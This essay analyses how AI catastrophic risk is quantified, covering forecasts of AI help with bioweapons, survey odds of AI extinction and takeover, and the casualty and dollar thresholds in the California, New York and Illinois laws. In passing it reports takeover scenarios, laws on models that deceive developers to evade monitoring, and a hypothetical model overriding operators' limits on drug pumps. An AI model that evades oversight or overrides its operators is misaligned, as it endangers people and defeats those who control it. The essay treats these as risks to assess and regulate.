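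Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. The estimate from the 15 people who had predicted the trial best fell from 0.18 to 0.10 percent.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to suppose that a future trial found 25 percent of people succeeded with AI and only 5 percent without it. Their median estimate of outbreak risk then rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. This increase of 0.4 percentage points, for a 20-point gain in the laboratory, is less than half the 0.9 points that Righetti's model produces for a 10-point gain. The forecasters evidently see the laboratory as less of a bottleneck than he does, or expect fewer people to try.

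### How long the trial result will last

Other evidence from 2026 points to more uplift than the trial found, though none of it comes from novices doing laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on computer-based biology questions and exercises, and those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without. AI can supply an answer on a screen, but novices in the laboratory trial often couldn't tell when an answer was wrong, and some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

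The laboratory trial also measured novices, using models that are now more than a year old. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes AI agents that carry out some biological design work themselves, and argues that they also let experts do more. In Righetti's table, biology PhDs account for most of the present risk. Doubling their success raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.16 to 0.28 percent even if novices' success stays the same, so a trial of novices could miss an important part of AI's effect.

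The forecasters' median prediction was that the success rate with AI would be 7 percent if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030. Some of the same institute's earlier respondents had greatly underestimated how quickly AI's test scores would rise, so these forecasts of laboratory skill may also be too low.

### Do the numbers help?

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), by Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, makes the fullest recent case for quantifying these risks. It generalizes Righetti's approach, borrowing event trees, fault trees and simulation from reactor risk assessment. An analyst chooses scenarios, breaks each into steps, estimates the risk without AI, picks indicators such as test scores, asks experts how each score would change each step, and combines the answers by simulation. The aim is a statement such as "if a model scores above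 this level, we are 90 percent confident that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year".

They argue that numbers show where people disagree and are much easier to refute than a word like "significantly." Righetti's work supports the first claim. A reader who thinks his result is too high can say which factor is too high and change it in an interactive version of the model. Two people who merely call the risk "serious" or "speculative" may not know whether they disagree about laboratory skill or about how many people want to start an epidemic.

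The second claim is only partly true here. The trial tested one factor and showed that most forecasters were wrong about it, but nobody can check the final probability in any reasonable time. At 1.05 percent a year, the chance of a decade without an epidemic is 90 percent, and at 0.15 percent it is over 98 percent, so ten years without one would barely help distinguish the two estimates. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that data on actual harm from AI are scarce. They developed their method on cyberattacks, where there is more to check it against.

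Critics of such models can fairly object that running 100,000 simulations does not make guessed inputs more accurate. The trial strengthens this objection, because specialists misjudged a quantity that researchers could measure, and the model also needs estimates of quantities that nobody can measure. The range from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths reflects this uncertainty, but people who repeat the result will be tempted to quote only the 14,000 figure.

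Comparisons between scenarios are more reliable than the totals. Righetti used the same values for spread and for deaths per epidemic in both scenarios, so errors in them cancel out of the sevenfold increase, much as population density canceled out of the comparison between anthrax and the hydrogen bomb. The increase still depends on his assumptions about laboratory success and willingness. A company deciding whether AI makes the danger worse can use the ratio, but a government deciding how much to spend needs the total, which is far less certain.

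Some newer models are designed to avoid false precision. Murray and colleagues describe one that uses broad bands instead of precise probabilities and combines a harm's severity and likelihood in a ten-level risk matrix. Averaging Righetti's inputs in different ways gives estimates of 14,000, 26,250 and 65,000 deaths. If each band of deaths covered a factor of ten, all three would fall in the 10,000 to 100,000 band.

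## Survey odds of an AI catastrophe

The forecasters who put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3 percent were judging a specific kind of event. Researchers have also asked for the odds of an AI catastrophe without specifying how it would happen. They and the campaigners who cite them often compare its severity to that of nuclear war, but they have not always meant the same thing by it.

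### Nuclear war as a measure of scale

In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the field behind chatbots. They asked whether it was "plausible" that decisions made by AI systems could lead this century to a catastrophe "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Of those who took a side, 36 percent agreed. News reports later described this as fear of a "nuclear-level catastrophe", a label that appears in the paper but that respondents never saw.

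All-out nuclear war is an imprecise measure of how bad a catastrophe would be. Estimates of the deaths in such a war between the United States and Russia range from a few hundred million, counting only blast, fire and radiation, to about 5 billion, counting the famine that might follow if soot blocked the sun. Some respondents found the comparison too strong but said they would have agreed with a milder statement, so Michael and colleagues think the 36 percent figure understates how many are seriously worried.

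The word "plausible" has the opposite effect, because someone who puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 and someone who puts it at 1 in 2 could both call it plausible. The 36 percent is the share of respondents who agreed, not the probability of a catastrophe, so multiplying it by a death toll would be meaningless. Only 327 people responded, about 5 percent of the researchers who qualified.

### Nuclear war as a priority and a model for policy

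In May 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and executives, including Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's Sam Altman, signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. It calls for making the reduction of that risk "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement is about how much attention the risk deserves, so a person could sign it while thinking nuclear war far more likely. A small chance of losing everyone might deserve as much effort as a larger chance of losing a tenth of humanity.

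Headlines strengthened the claim on the day it was released. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", and Engadget's *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war* went a little further. Readers could take either headline to mean that the two risks are equally likely, equally deadly or equally urgent. Only equal urgency is close to what people signed. The two risks can't be equally deadly, because extinction would kill more people than any nuclear war that left survivors.

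Other writers use nuclear weapons as a model for policy. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks slowing the AI race could be harder than negotiating the arms treaties of the Cold War. That comparison is about diplomacy and doesn't depend on the death toll. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites both the 2023 statement and survey odds to argue for worldwide coordination to halt the race.

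In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies asked the US government, in *Pacing the Frontier*, to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Their statement warns of losing control of AI but does not mention extinction, deaths or nuclear war, so a reader can agree with it without accepting any particular estimate of the odds of catastrophe.

### How wording moves the odds

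The most cited odds come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. They asked randomly chosen groups different versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Version | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 5% | 16.2% |
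| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |

The third version describes only one way AI could cause the outcome, so it can't be more likely than the first. Its median estimate was still twice as high, probably because naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine. Across all the wordings, including a separate question about "extremely bad" outcomes, 38 to 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more.

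Wording had a similar effect on forecasts of when machines would outperform people at every task. Respondents who named the year by which the chance would reach 50 percent chose a date 17 years away. Others instead gave the chance by each of several fixed years, and their answers implied a 50 percent chance after 34 years.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answers the complaint that worried researchers were more likely to respond by noting that the median was also 5 percent among people who had given the subject little or no thought. This is good evidence against that kind of bias, but it also means that people who have barely considered the question give the headline figure. Some may write 5 percent when they mean "very unlikely". If they mean 0.01 percent, their estimate is 500 times too high.

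Definitions can affect these estimates even more than framing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates of "doom" from under 0.01 percent to 99.9 percent, and notes that the word can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or some other catastrophe. It lists 46 percent for Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback. Christiano gave that number in a 2023 post as the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. In the same post, he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent and the chance that most people would die at 20 percent.

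The estimates also differ in their time limits and conditions. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Anthropic's Evan Hubinger gave more than 10 percent for extinction within a decade, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50 percent without a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 percent within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. An average of the three would not be the probability of any defined event.

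The choice of respondents can matter more than all of this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a mean answer of 50.5 percent to a slightly reworded version of the first question in the table. The organizers also offered ranges instead of a blank space, but the people who chose to attend were probably more worried to begin with.

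### Turning odds into deaths

About 8.2 billion people are alive, so a 1 percent chance of extinction comes to 82 million expected deaths, roughly the number of people who died in the Second World War. A 10 percent chance of an event that kills 820 million people has the same expected toll.

The number of expected deaths per year depends on the period the odds cover. If the 1 percent applies to a whole century, it averages 820,000 deaths a year, fewer than the roughly 1.2 million people who die on the world's roads annually. If it applies to next year alone, it equals 82 million deaths in that year. Many published odds don't specify a period, so readers can't tell which comparison is right.

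The researchers' median of 5 percent gives an expected toll of 410 million, and their mean of 16.2 percent gives about 1.3 billion. The mean is the better choice if each researcher is equally likely to be right, for the same reason that Righetti's expected deaths required a mean. But neither product is strictly a number of deaths, because the question covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and people could survive disempowerment.

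The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament avoided this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and the rest specialists. The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The first three columns below give the median forecasts for 2100. The last column assumes that every catastrophe short of extinction kills 10 percent of today's population, the minimum under the definition.

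| Risk and forecasters | Catastrophe | Extinction | Minimum expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, superforecasters | 2.1% | 0.38% | 46 million |
| AI, AI specialists | 12% | 3% | 320 million |
| Nuclear, superforecasters | 4% | 0.07% | 38 million |
| Nuclear, nuclear specialists | 8% | 0.55% | 106 million |

For the AI specialists, a 9 percent chance of losing 820 million people gives 74 million expected deaths, and a 3 percent chance of losing everyone gives another 246 million. These figures are rough because the medians for the two questions may come from different people.

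This is the most useful comparison between AI and nuclear war because the forecasters judged both risks by the same definitions. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but AI extinction about five times as likely as nuclear extinction. These differences nearly cancel out, so "on par with nuclear war" is a fair summary of their minimum expected deaths from AI. The specialists' figure is three times as high for AI as for nuclear war, but different specialists judged each risk, and each group may have been unusually worried about its own subject.

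Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the two groups of forecasters disagreed most about AI. Four months of discussion barely changed either group's views, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

### Whether 82 million is too low or too high

Many philosophers think that expected deaths greatly understate how bad extinction would be because they omit everyone who would otherwise have been born. Derek Parfit gave the best-known version of this argument in 1984. He compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of people, and a war that kills everyone, and argued that the difference between the second and third is much greater than the difference between the first and second, because civilization could recover after the second.

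If humanity would otherwise last another 10,000 years, with 100 million births a year, extinction would prevent a trillion births. A 1 percent chance of extinction would then mean an expected loss of 10 billion future lives, about 120 times the 82 million. People who think that nobody is harmed by never being born would not count these lives. Those who do count them still have to guess how long humanity would last, and the result depends almost wholly on that guess.

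The main objection to basing policy on such products is that anyone who can describe a scenario with a nonzero probability can demand a response. With a trillion future lives at stake, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction counts as a million lives lost, and assuming a longer future makes the number larger.

The objection is very strong against one-in-a-million odds, but the survey figures are much larger. At 1 percent, the expected toll is enormous even if future people are not counted. However, nobody can check the survey figures, because an estimate like the 5 percent has no components to examine. Rasmussen's team built its core-melt probability from the failure rates of pumps and valves, and regulators still ended up calling its overall risk estimate unreliable.

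Grace replies that a government deciding whether to rush or regulate a technology has to guess at its dangers, and that the stated guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. She advises treating the figures as rough and responding with more careful analysis instead of acting on the exact numbers.

That seems right, but it still leaves room for action. If the true chance were only 0.01 percent, the expected toll among some 340 million Americans would be 34,000 deaths, not far below the 42,000 whom synthetic opioids killed in the year to April 2025. Measures worth taking at those odds are justified whether or not the researchers meant 5 percent, but the case for more expensive ones, such as giving up years of economic growth, depends on whether they did.

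### What forecasting records can show

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts about AI with what happened (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September.

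The researchers who gave the extinction odds have also made some very large forecasting errors. In December 2024, the median forecast in the next survey in Grace's series was that AI would solve a mathematics problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems.

Some forecasts have been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a different group, whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, against an actual 40.7. The same group underestimated the result on a cybersecurity test by 20 points.

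The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives little support for trusting the specialists' 3 percent more than the superforecasters' 0.38 percent. On 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

Even if the specialists had clearly forecast AI progress better than the superforecasters, that would not settle the disagreement over extinction, because an extinction forecast also depends on what happens once AI is powerful enough to cause it. Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38 percent by assuming a 50 percent chance that AI would become that powerful by 2100. Raising that chance to 100 percent would raise the estimate only to 0.76 percent, a quarter of the specialists' figure. The rest of the gap depends on judgments about what such an AI would do, whether people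 could stop it and how many would die, and none of the questions Todd scored tested those judgments.

Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the best-known AI forecasters have done well on technical progress and much worse on politics, geopolitics and culture. The death toll of a crisis depends heavily on politics, as the pandemic cases showed, so skill at predicting technical progress may help little in predicting it.

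Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the best AI forecasters match or beat top humans on ordinary questions, but that nobody yet knows how well this carries over to unusual ones. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered Grace's question. Their 10% is twice the researchers' median, but it is weak independent evidence because the models learned from human writing that includes the same debate.

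### A takeover within three years

In November 2026 Christiano, who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, opened a lecture in Toronto by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and a person trying to stop them would be as powerless as someone trying to stop the US military. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as calling it "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

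A week later, speaking as a private citizen, he said that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He put the risk significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions.

These probabilities do not include a death toll. Christiano thought it "reasonably likely many people would die" during a takeover or soon after, but he also said losing control would be terrible even if everyone survived. At a 10 percent chance of takeover, the expected toll is 8.2 million if takeovers kill 1 percent of people and 820 million if they kill everyone. His 2023 figures implied that about half of all takeovers would kill most people, but he may have changed his mind since.

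He came closest to giving a number when he told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. Cancer, the leading cause of death in Canada, accounts for about a quarter of deaths. For AI to overtake it, each person's chance of dying in an AI accident would have to exceed about one in five.

Unlike most of the odds in these surveys, the one-year figure covers a specific period. But, as with Righetti's epidemic estimates, an uneventful year would barely test it.

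## Death and dollar thresholds in AI laws and company policies

Christiano gave odds of an AI takeover but no death toll. American AI laws instead set a harm threshold, the number of people harmed or dollars of damage above which a risk counts as catastrophic, but describe the likelihood only as "foreseeable and material".

The wording comes from SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that one of the most powerful AI models will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

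- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human supervision
- evading the control of its developer or user

New York and Illinois have adopted almost exactly the same definition. An early draft of New York's law, the RAISE Act, set the threshold at 100 people, but the final text, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), sets it at "more than fifty". The table compares these laws with California's vetoed SB 1047, the European Union's AI Act and three company policies. Companies often rewrite their policies, so each company row gives the date of the version used.

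| Law or policy | People | Money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | mass casualties, no number | $500 million | vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | more than 50 killed or seriously injured | more than $1 billion | in force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | same | same | in force from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | same | same | in force from January 2027, frameworks and audits from 2028 |
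| EU AI Act, systemic risk | no number | no number | in force |
| EU AI Act, serious incident | one death | serious harm to property | in force |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | thousands killed or gravely injured | hundreds of billions of dollars | company policy |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | thousands of deaths, as an example | hundreds of billions of dollars, as an example | company policy, since revised |
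| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | a mass casualty event, no number | none | company policy, since revised |

The EU's AI Act takes the broadest approach, defining systemic risk by large-scale effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. It presumes that a model is powerful enough to pose such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The company must then assess and reduce the risk, even if no one can estimate a death toll.

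### What crossing a line triggers

The duties in the three state laws don't begin when a model becomes able to harm more than 50 people. They depend on size. The laws cover developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and the heaviest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The harm threshold determines which dangers these large companies have to write about:

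- They must publish a framework explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, and must follow it.
- They must summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model.
- In California and New York, they must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

Any covered developer, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident", which includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. California allows 15 days and New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, but all three states require a report within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Other kinds of incident have a much lower threshold. A developer must report losing control of a model if one person is injured. It must also report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, even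 if nobody is hurt.

Only Illinois requires an audit. From January 2028, an independent auditor must check each large developer's compliance every year, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes California's law for lacking an audit requirement, which leaves the state to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

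None of the three laws bans companies from releasing a dangerous model. SB 1047 would have, and the early New York State Senate draft would have banned releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm".

Some AI companies' policies call for a halt under certain conditions. OpenAI's 2025 framework required safeguards before the company released any model with "High" capability in a dangerous area. If a model had "Critical" capability, the framework called for halting development until the company had worked out adequate safeguards. Anthropic's 2023 policy promised a pause if its safety measures did not keep up with its models, but the company loosened that promise in 2026.

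The state laws give such promises some legal force, because a large developer that breaks its own published framework can be fined. California allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), and Illinois copied New York's limits. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of that revenue. A company can also avoid the fine by changing its framework first, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

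### Where 50 and $1 billion came from

SB 1047 covered mass casualties from weapons without specifying a number of casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks and crimes, and other grave harms of "comparable severity". The United Nations used the same kind of open-ended comparison to define weapons of mass destruction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security. He appointed a working group to advise on a replacement.

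In July 2025, the draft of SB 53 set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes a definition that covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". By September, the threshold had dropped to 50 and the wording had been cut to "single incident". The lower number brings in more events, but the shorter phrase leaves some out.

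The same committee's September analysis lists 13 ways in which lawmakers had narrowed the bill to satisfy its opponents, such as dropping a requirement for audits from 2030 and cutting the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million. The list doesn't include the new casualty threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained the three kinds of conduct. Following the working group, it argued that the law should target marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what older technologies such as search engines already created. This is close to what biosecurity researchers call uplift. The committee's discussion of the definition doesn't show how either 50 people or $1 billion was calculated.

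New York adopted its 50-casualty threshold through bargaining. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace its text with California's, and that she and the sponsor then agreed on a version built largely from the California law. Illinois copied the definition a few months later. Three states now use the same threshold, but two of them took it from California, which did not explain its choice, so the three laws are not separate judgments that 50 is right.

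Both committee analyses also misstate the threshold. They describe catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 100 deaths (in July) or more than 50 deaths (in September), although both versions of the bill also counted serious injuries. The omission matters for events like the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed 13 people and severely injured about 50. If an AI system had given the attackers expert help, the total of about 63 casualties would have passed the statutory threshold, but the 13 deaths would have fallen far short of the one in the committee's summary.

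### The implied price of a person

A law that treats 50 casualties and $1 billion as equally catastrophic implies a value of $20 million per casualty. The Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million per expected death, which makes $1 billion equivalent to about 70 deaths, so the state laws give somewhat more weight to people than federal economists do.

The gap is much wider for injuries. The department values a "serious" injury, the third of six levels on its scale, at 10.5 percent of a death, or about $1.5 million. Fifty such injuries come to about $75 million, but the state laws treat them as equal to $1 billion in damage, roughly 13 times as much.

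| Threshold | People | Money | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | 100 casualties | $1 billion | $10 million |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | 50 casualties | $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI, 2025 | thousands of casualties | hundreds of billions of dollars | about $100 million |
| US Department of Transportation | 1 expected death | $14.2 million | $14.2 million |

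OpenAI's figure is rough because its definition gives no exact numbers. If "thousands" means 2,000 to 9,000 and "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion to $900 billion, the implied price per casualty ranges from $22 million to $450 million. The middle of that range is about seven times the government's value. This gap is partly why Righetti's estimate met OpenAI's threshold for people more easily than its threshold for money.

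Both figures are round numbers, and lawmakers probably never divided one by the other, so it would be unfair to claim that California has priced a life at $20 million. The calculation is more useful for showing the effect of testing casualties and property damage separately, with either one enough to make a risk catastrophic. Suppose a cyberattack by an unsupervised AI system kills 40 people and destroys $900 million in property. At the Department of Transportation's rate the total loss is about $1.5 billion, but the attack meets neither test. An attack that seriously injures 51 people and damages nothing meets the casualty test, with a loss of about $76 million. A single dollar total would fix this, but the state would have to put an official price on its residents' lives.

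The money test also leaves out much of what people would call economic damage. The statute counts damage to tangible and intangible property but not falls in the value of shares, so if an AI system caused a $1 trillion stock market crash, shareholders' losses would not count.

### What "one incident" and "materially contribute" exclude

The phrase "single incident" matters most when harm is spread out. Suppose hospitals use a model to run their drug pumps, and it repeatedly overrides the limits its operators set. Each week, one patient dies somewhere in the country. After a year, 52 people have died, more than the law's threshold of 50, but no single incident has killed more than one person. Each death would probably be reportable as a loss of control, but the danger would not count as a catastrophic risk, so the developer's framework would not have to address it.

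The same is true of fraud. If 20,000 criminals each use their own copy of a model to steal $100,000, the victims lose $2 billion in 20,000 separate incidents. A lawyer could argue that the same thefts are a single incident if one system runs the whole operation. The July draft's phrase "scheme, or course of conduct" would have made that argument much easier.

A rule that counts only the harm from a single incident would also exclude a danger like fentanyl, which kills people in many separate incidents. That exclusion may be reasonable, because states already have consumer protection, negligence and criminal law for harms that arrive steadily, and a slow accumulation gives regulators time to notice and respond that a sudden disaster does not. The rule's weakness is that software can make the same mistake in thousands of places, so a developer could cause as much total harm as a disaster without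 any single incident reaching the threshold.

"Materially contribute" is the looser of the two phrases, and the statute doesn't define it. Suppose a chemist plans an attack alone but gets stuck on one of ten steps, which a model solves. A prosecutor would call that a material contribution, but the developer would answer that the chemist did nine-tenths of the work. Policy analyst Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that New York's earlier text required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and the developer's actions to be a "substantial factor" in it. The final text dropped both tests, so more cases qualify.

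Exceptions narrow the definition somewhat. It excludes lawful activity by the federal government, an exception that would cover most military uses. It also excludes information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. A developer can therefore cite a textbook containing similar information in its defense, but not a rival's chatbot.

The wording on cyberattacks may be the definition's most important limit. The July draft covered a model that could "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack, but the final version covers only attacks the model carries out without meaningful human supervision. The definition apparently wouldn't cover a gang that used a model to write malicious software, directed the attack itself and shut down hospitals, killing 60 patients. The drafters may have wanted to avoid treating ordinary programming help as a catastrophic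 danger, but serious cyberattacks could very plausibly come from people directing an AI tool.

### Catastrophic in California, moderate in Britain

The British government's National Risk Register ranks emergencies the country might face and scores the impact of each on a five-level scale. The right-hand column shows where the AI thresholds fall on that scale.

| Level | Deaths | Economic cost | AI threshold at this level |
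|---|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | 1 to 8 | millions of pounds | EU serious incident |
| 2, limited | 9 to 40 | tens of millions | |
| 3, moderate | 41 to 200 | hundreds of millions | California, New York, Illinois |
| 4, significant | 201 to 1,000 | billions | |
| 5, catastrophic | more than 1,000 | tens of billions | OpenAI |

On the British planners' scale, 50 deaths and $1 billion (less than £1 billion) both fall in the middle level, which is labeled moderate. The American states call harm of this size catastrophic. That both thresholds fall in the same level suggests that $1 billion is a reasonable equivalent for 50 deaths, even if nobody calculated it.

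The match is worse for injuries, which are measured on a separate scale where fifty casualties reach only the second level. The register's implied cost per death also varies by level. Dividing the lowest cost at each level by the lowest number of deaths gives about £1 million per death at the bottom level and £10 million at the top, because each step up multiplies the money by ten and the deaths by only about five.

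The register also rates likelihood, on a scale from below 0.2 percent to above 25 percent. This lets a planner distinguish a moderate emergency that happens every few years from a catastrophic one that may never happen. The state laws set a single threshold for harm and have no scale for probability.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Other safety regulators have attached a probability to a death toll. In 2001 Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which oversees industrial safety, proposed treating an accident that kills 50 or more people in a single event as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. California's threshold also uses 50 people and a single event, but it doesn't include a probability.

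This is a risk threshold, which limits the probability of a given amount of harm. A capability threshold instead requires safeguards once a model can do something specific, such as help a person with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider risk thresholds more principled because they address the harm directly, but much harder to apply because nobody can estimate the risk reliably. They recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those for day-to-day decisions.

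Whether an AI company would meet the British limit of 1 in 5,000 (0.02 percent) a year depends on which risk estimate the regulator believes and how it divides responsibility among companies, and a company's lawyers would contest both. Righetti's scenario raises the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic by 0.9 percentage points, which is 45 times the limit. Using the smaller effect from the laboratory trial, the increase is about 0.05 points, or 2.5 times the limit. But the British limit applies to one industrial site, and several companies make leading models. If five companies share the 0.05 points equally, each is responsible for 0.01 points, which is within the limit.

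A capability threshold avoids most of this argument because a company can test a model before releasing it. Companies may also prefer it because a risk threshold would oblige them to publish what probability of killing thousands of people they consider acceptable, and they would want to avoid the bad publicity. Engineers in older industries have had to get used to such numbers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, adopted numerical safety goals in 1986.

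Capability thresholds still require someone to guess how a capability would lead to harm. In the laboratory trial, AI that rivaled virologists on a written test gave novices no clear advantage in lab work. A threshold based on the test alone would have raised a false alarm about novices, though it might have been right about experts.

SB 53 uses part of each approach. It defines the harm and requires each large developer to describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model has capabilities that could cause that harm. This resembles the order that Koessler and colleagues recommend. But the state doesn't set an acceptable probability of that harm, so two companies could set very different thresholds and both comply. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to make that decision. This seems right, since the companies profit from the models and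 the public bears much of the risk.

### Whether 50 deaths and extinction should share a label

Supporters of a low number can argue that a legal duty needs a clear trigger. After an attack, an official can check whether there were more than 50 casualties but can't say exactly when casualties become "mass". This argument is strong for incident reports but weaker for the frameworks, which deal with events that haven't happened. A threshold of 50 is little help to a company that doesn't know whether its model could contribute to 20 deaths or 20,000.

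A better argument for a low threshold is that the same ability can often cause both smaller and larger death tolls. A model that could help someone kill 60 people with a nerve agent might help a more competent person kill several thousand, so a company that waits until thousands of deaths look plausible has waited too long. The duties are also mostly to keep records and report, which is reasonable to require at a low level of harm.

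One objection to the label "catastrophic risk" is that it covers events of very different sizes. Extinction would kill about 160 million times as many people as the smallest event that counts as a catastrophe in California. When a company reports that it has assessed "catastrophic risk" and found it low, a reader can't tell whether it considered a chemical attack on a train station, a pandemic or the end of humanity. California's law permits "multiple-tiered thresholds" but doesn't require them, and the maximum fine is the same however large the danger a company failed to disclose.

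SB 53 also does not provide for anyone to reconsider the number. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only to the definitions of the models and companies the law covers. New York's new AI office can recommend changes to any part of that state's law in its annual reports, which begin in 2028.

The objection seems right about the label, but 50 casualties is a sensible threshold for requiring a report. It is a poor choice as the only threshold, because the measures worth taking against a moderate emergency cost much less than those worth taking against a global one. Lawmakers could keep the present duties at 50 casualties and add a higher tier that requires outside approval before a company releases a model. That tier could start at 1,000 deaths, the point at which an event counts as catastrophic on the British scale.

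Such a tier would bring back the problem that defeated the pandemic index in 2009, because officials would have to categorize a danger before they had good evidence. If they guessed wrong, they would delay a harmless model or allow the release of a dangerous one. The present laws avoid this problem by treating all catastrophic risks alike and letting the company that built a model decide whether to release it.

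## What the death counts leave out: correlation, attribution and escalation

The state AI laws count the casualties of a single incident, and most casualty equivalences likewise count the deaths from one bomb, one cloud or one accident. That count does not reflect whether the event happens along with many others (correlation), whether anyone knows who caused it (attribution) or whether it starts a war (escalation). A difference in any of these can make two threats with equal death tolls very different problems for a government.

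### A thousand accidents or one disaster

Suppose 1,000 chemical plants each have a 1 in 1,000 chance every year of an accident that kills 1,000 people, and the accidents are independent. Now suppose instead that all the plants run the same control software, and the only danger is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a fault that wrecks every plant at once and kills a million people. Expected deaths are 1,000 a year in both cases, and the neighbors of any one plant face the same risk. The table shows how likely each yearly toll is.

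| Deaths in a year | Independent accidents | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 0 |
| 2,000 | 18.4% | 0 |
| 3,000 to 5,000 | 8.0% | 0 |
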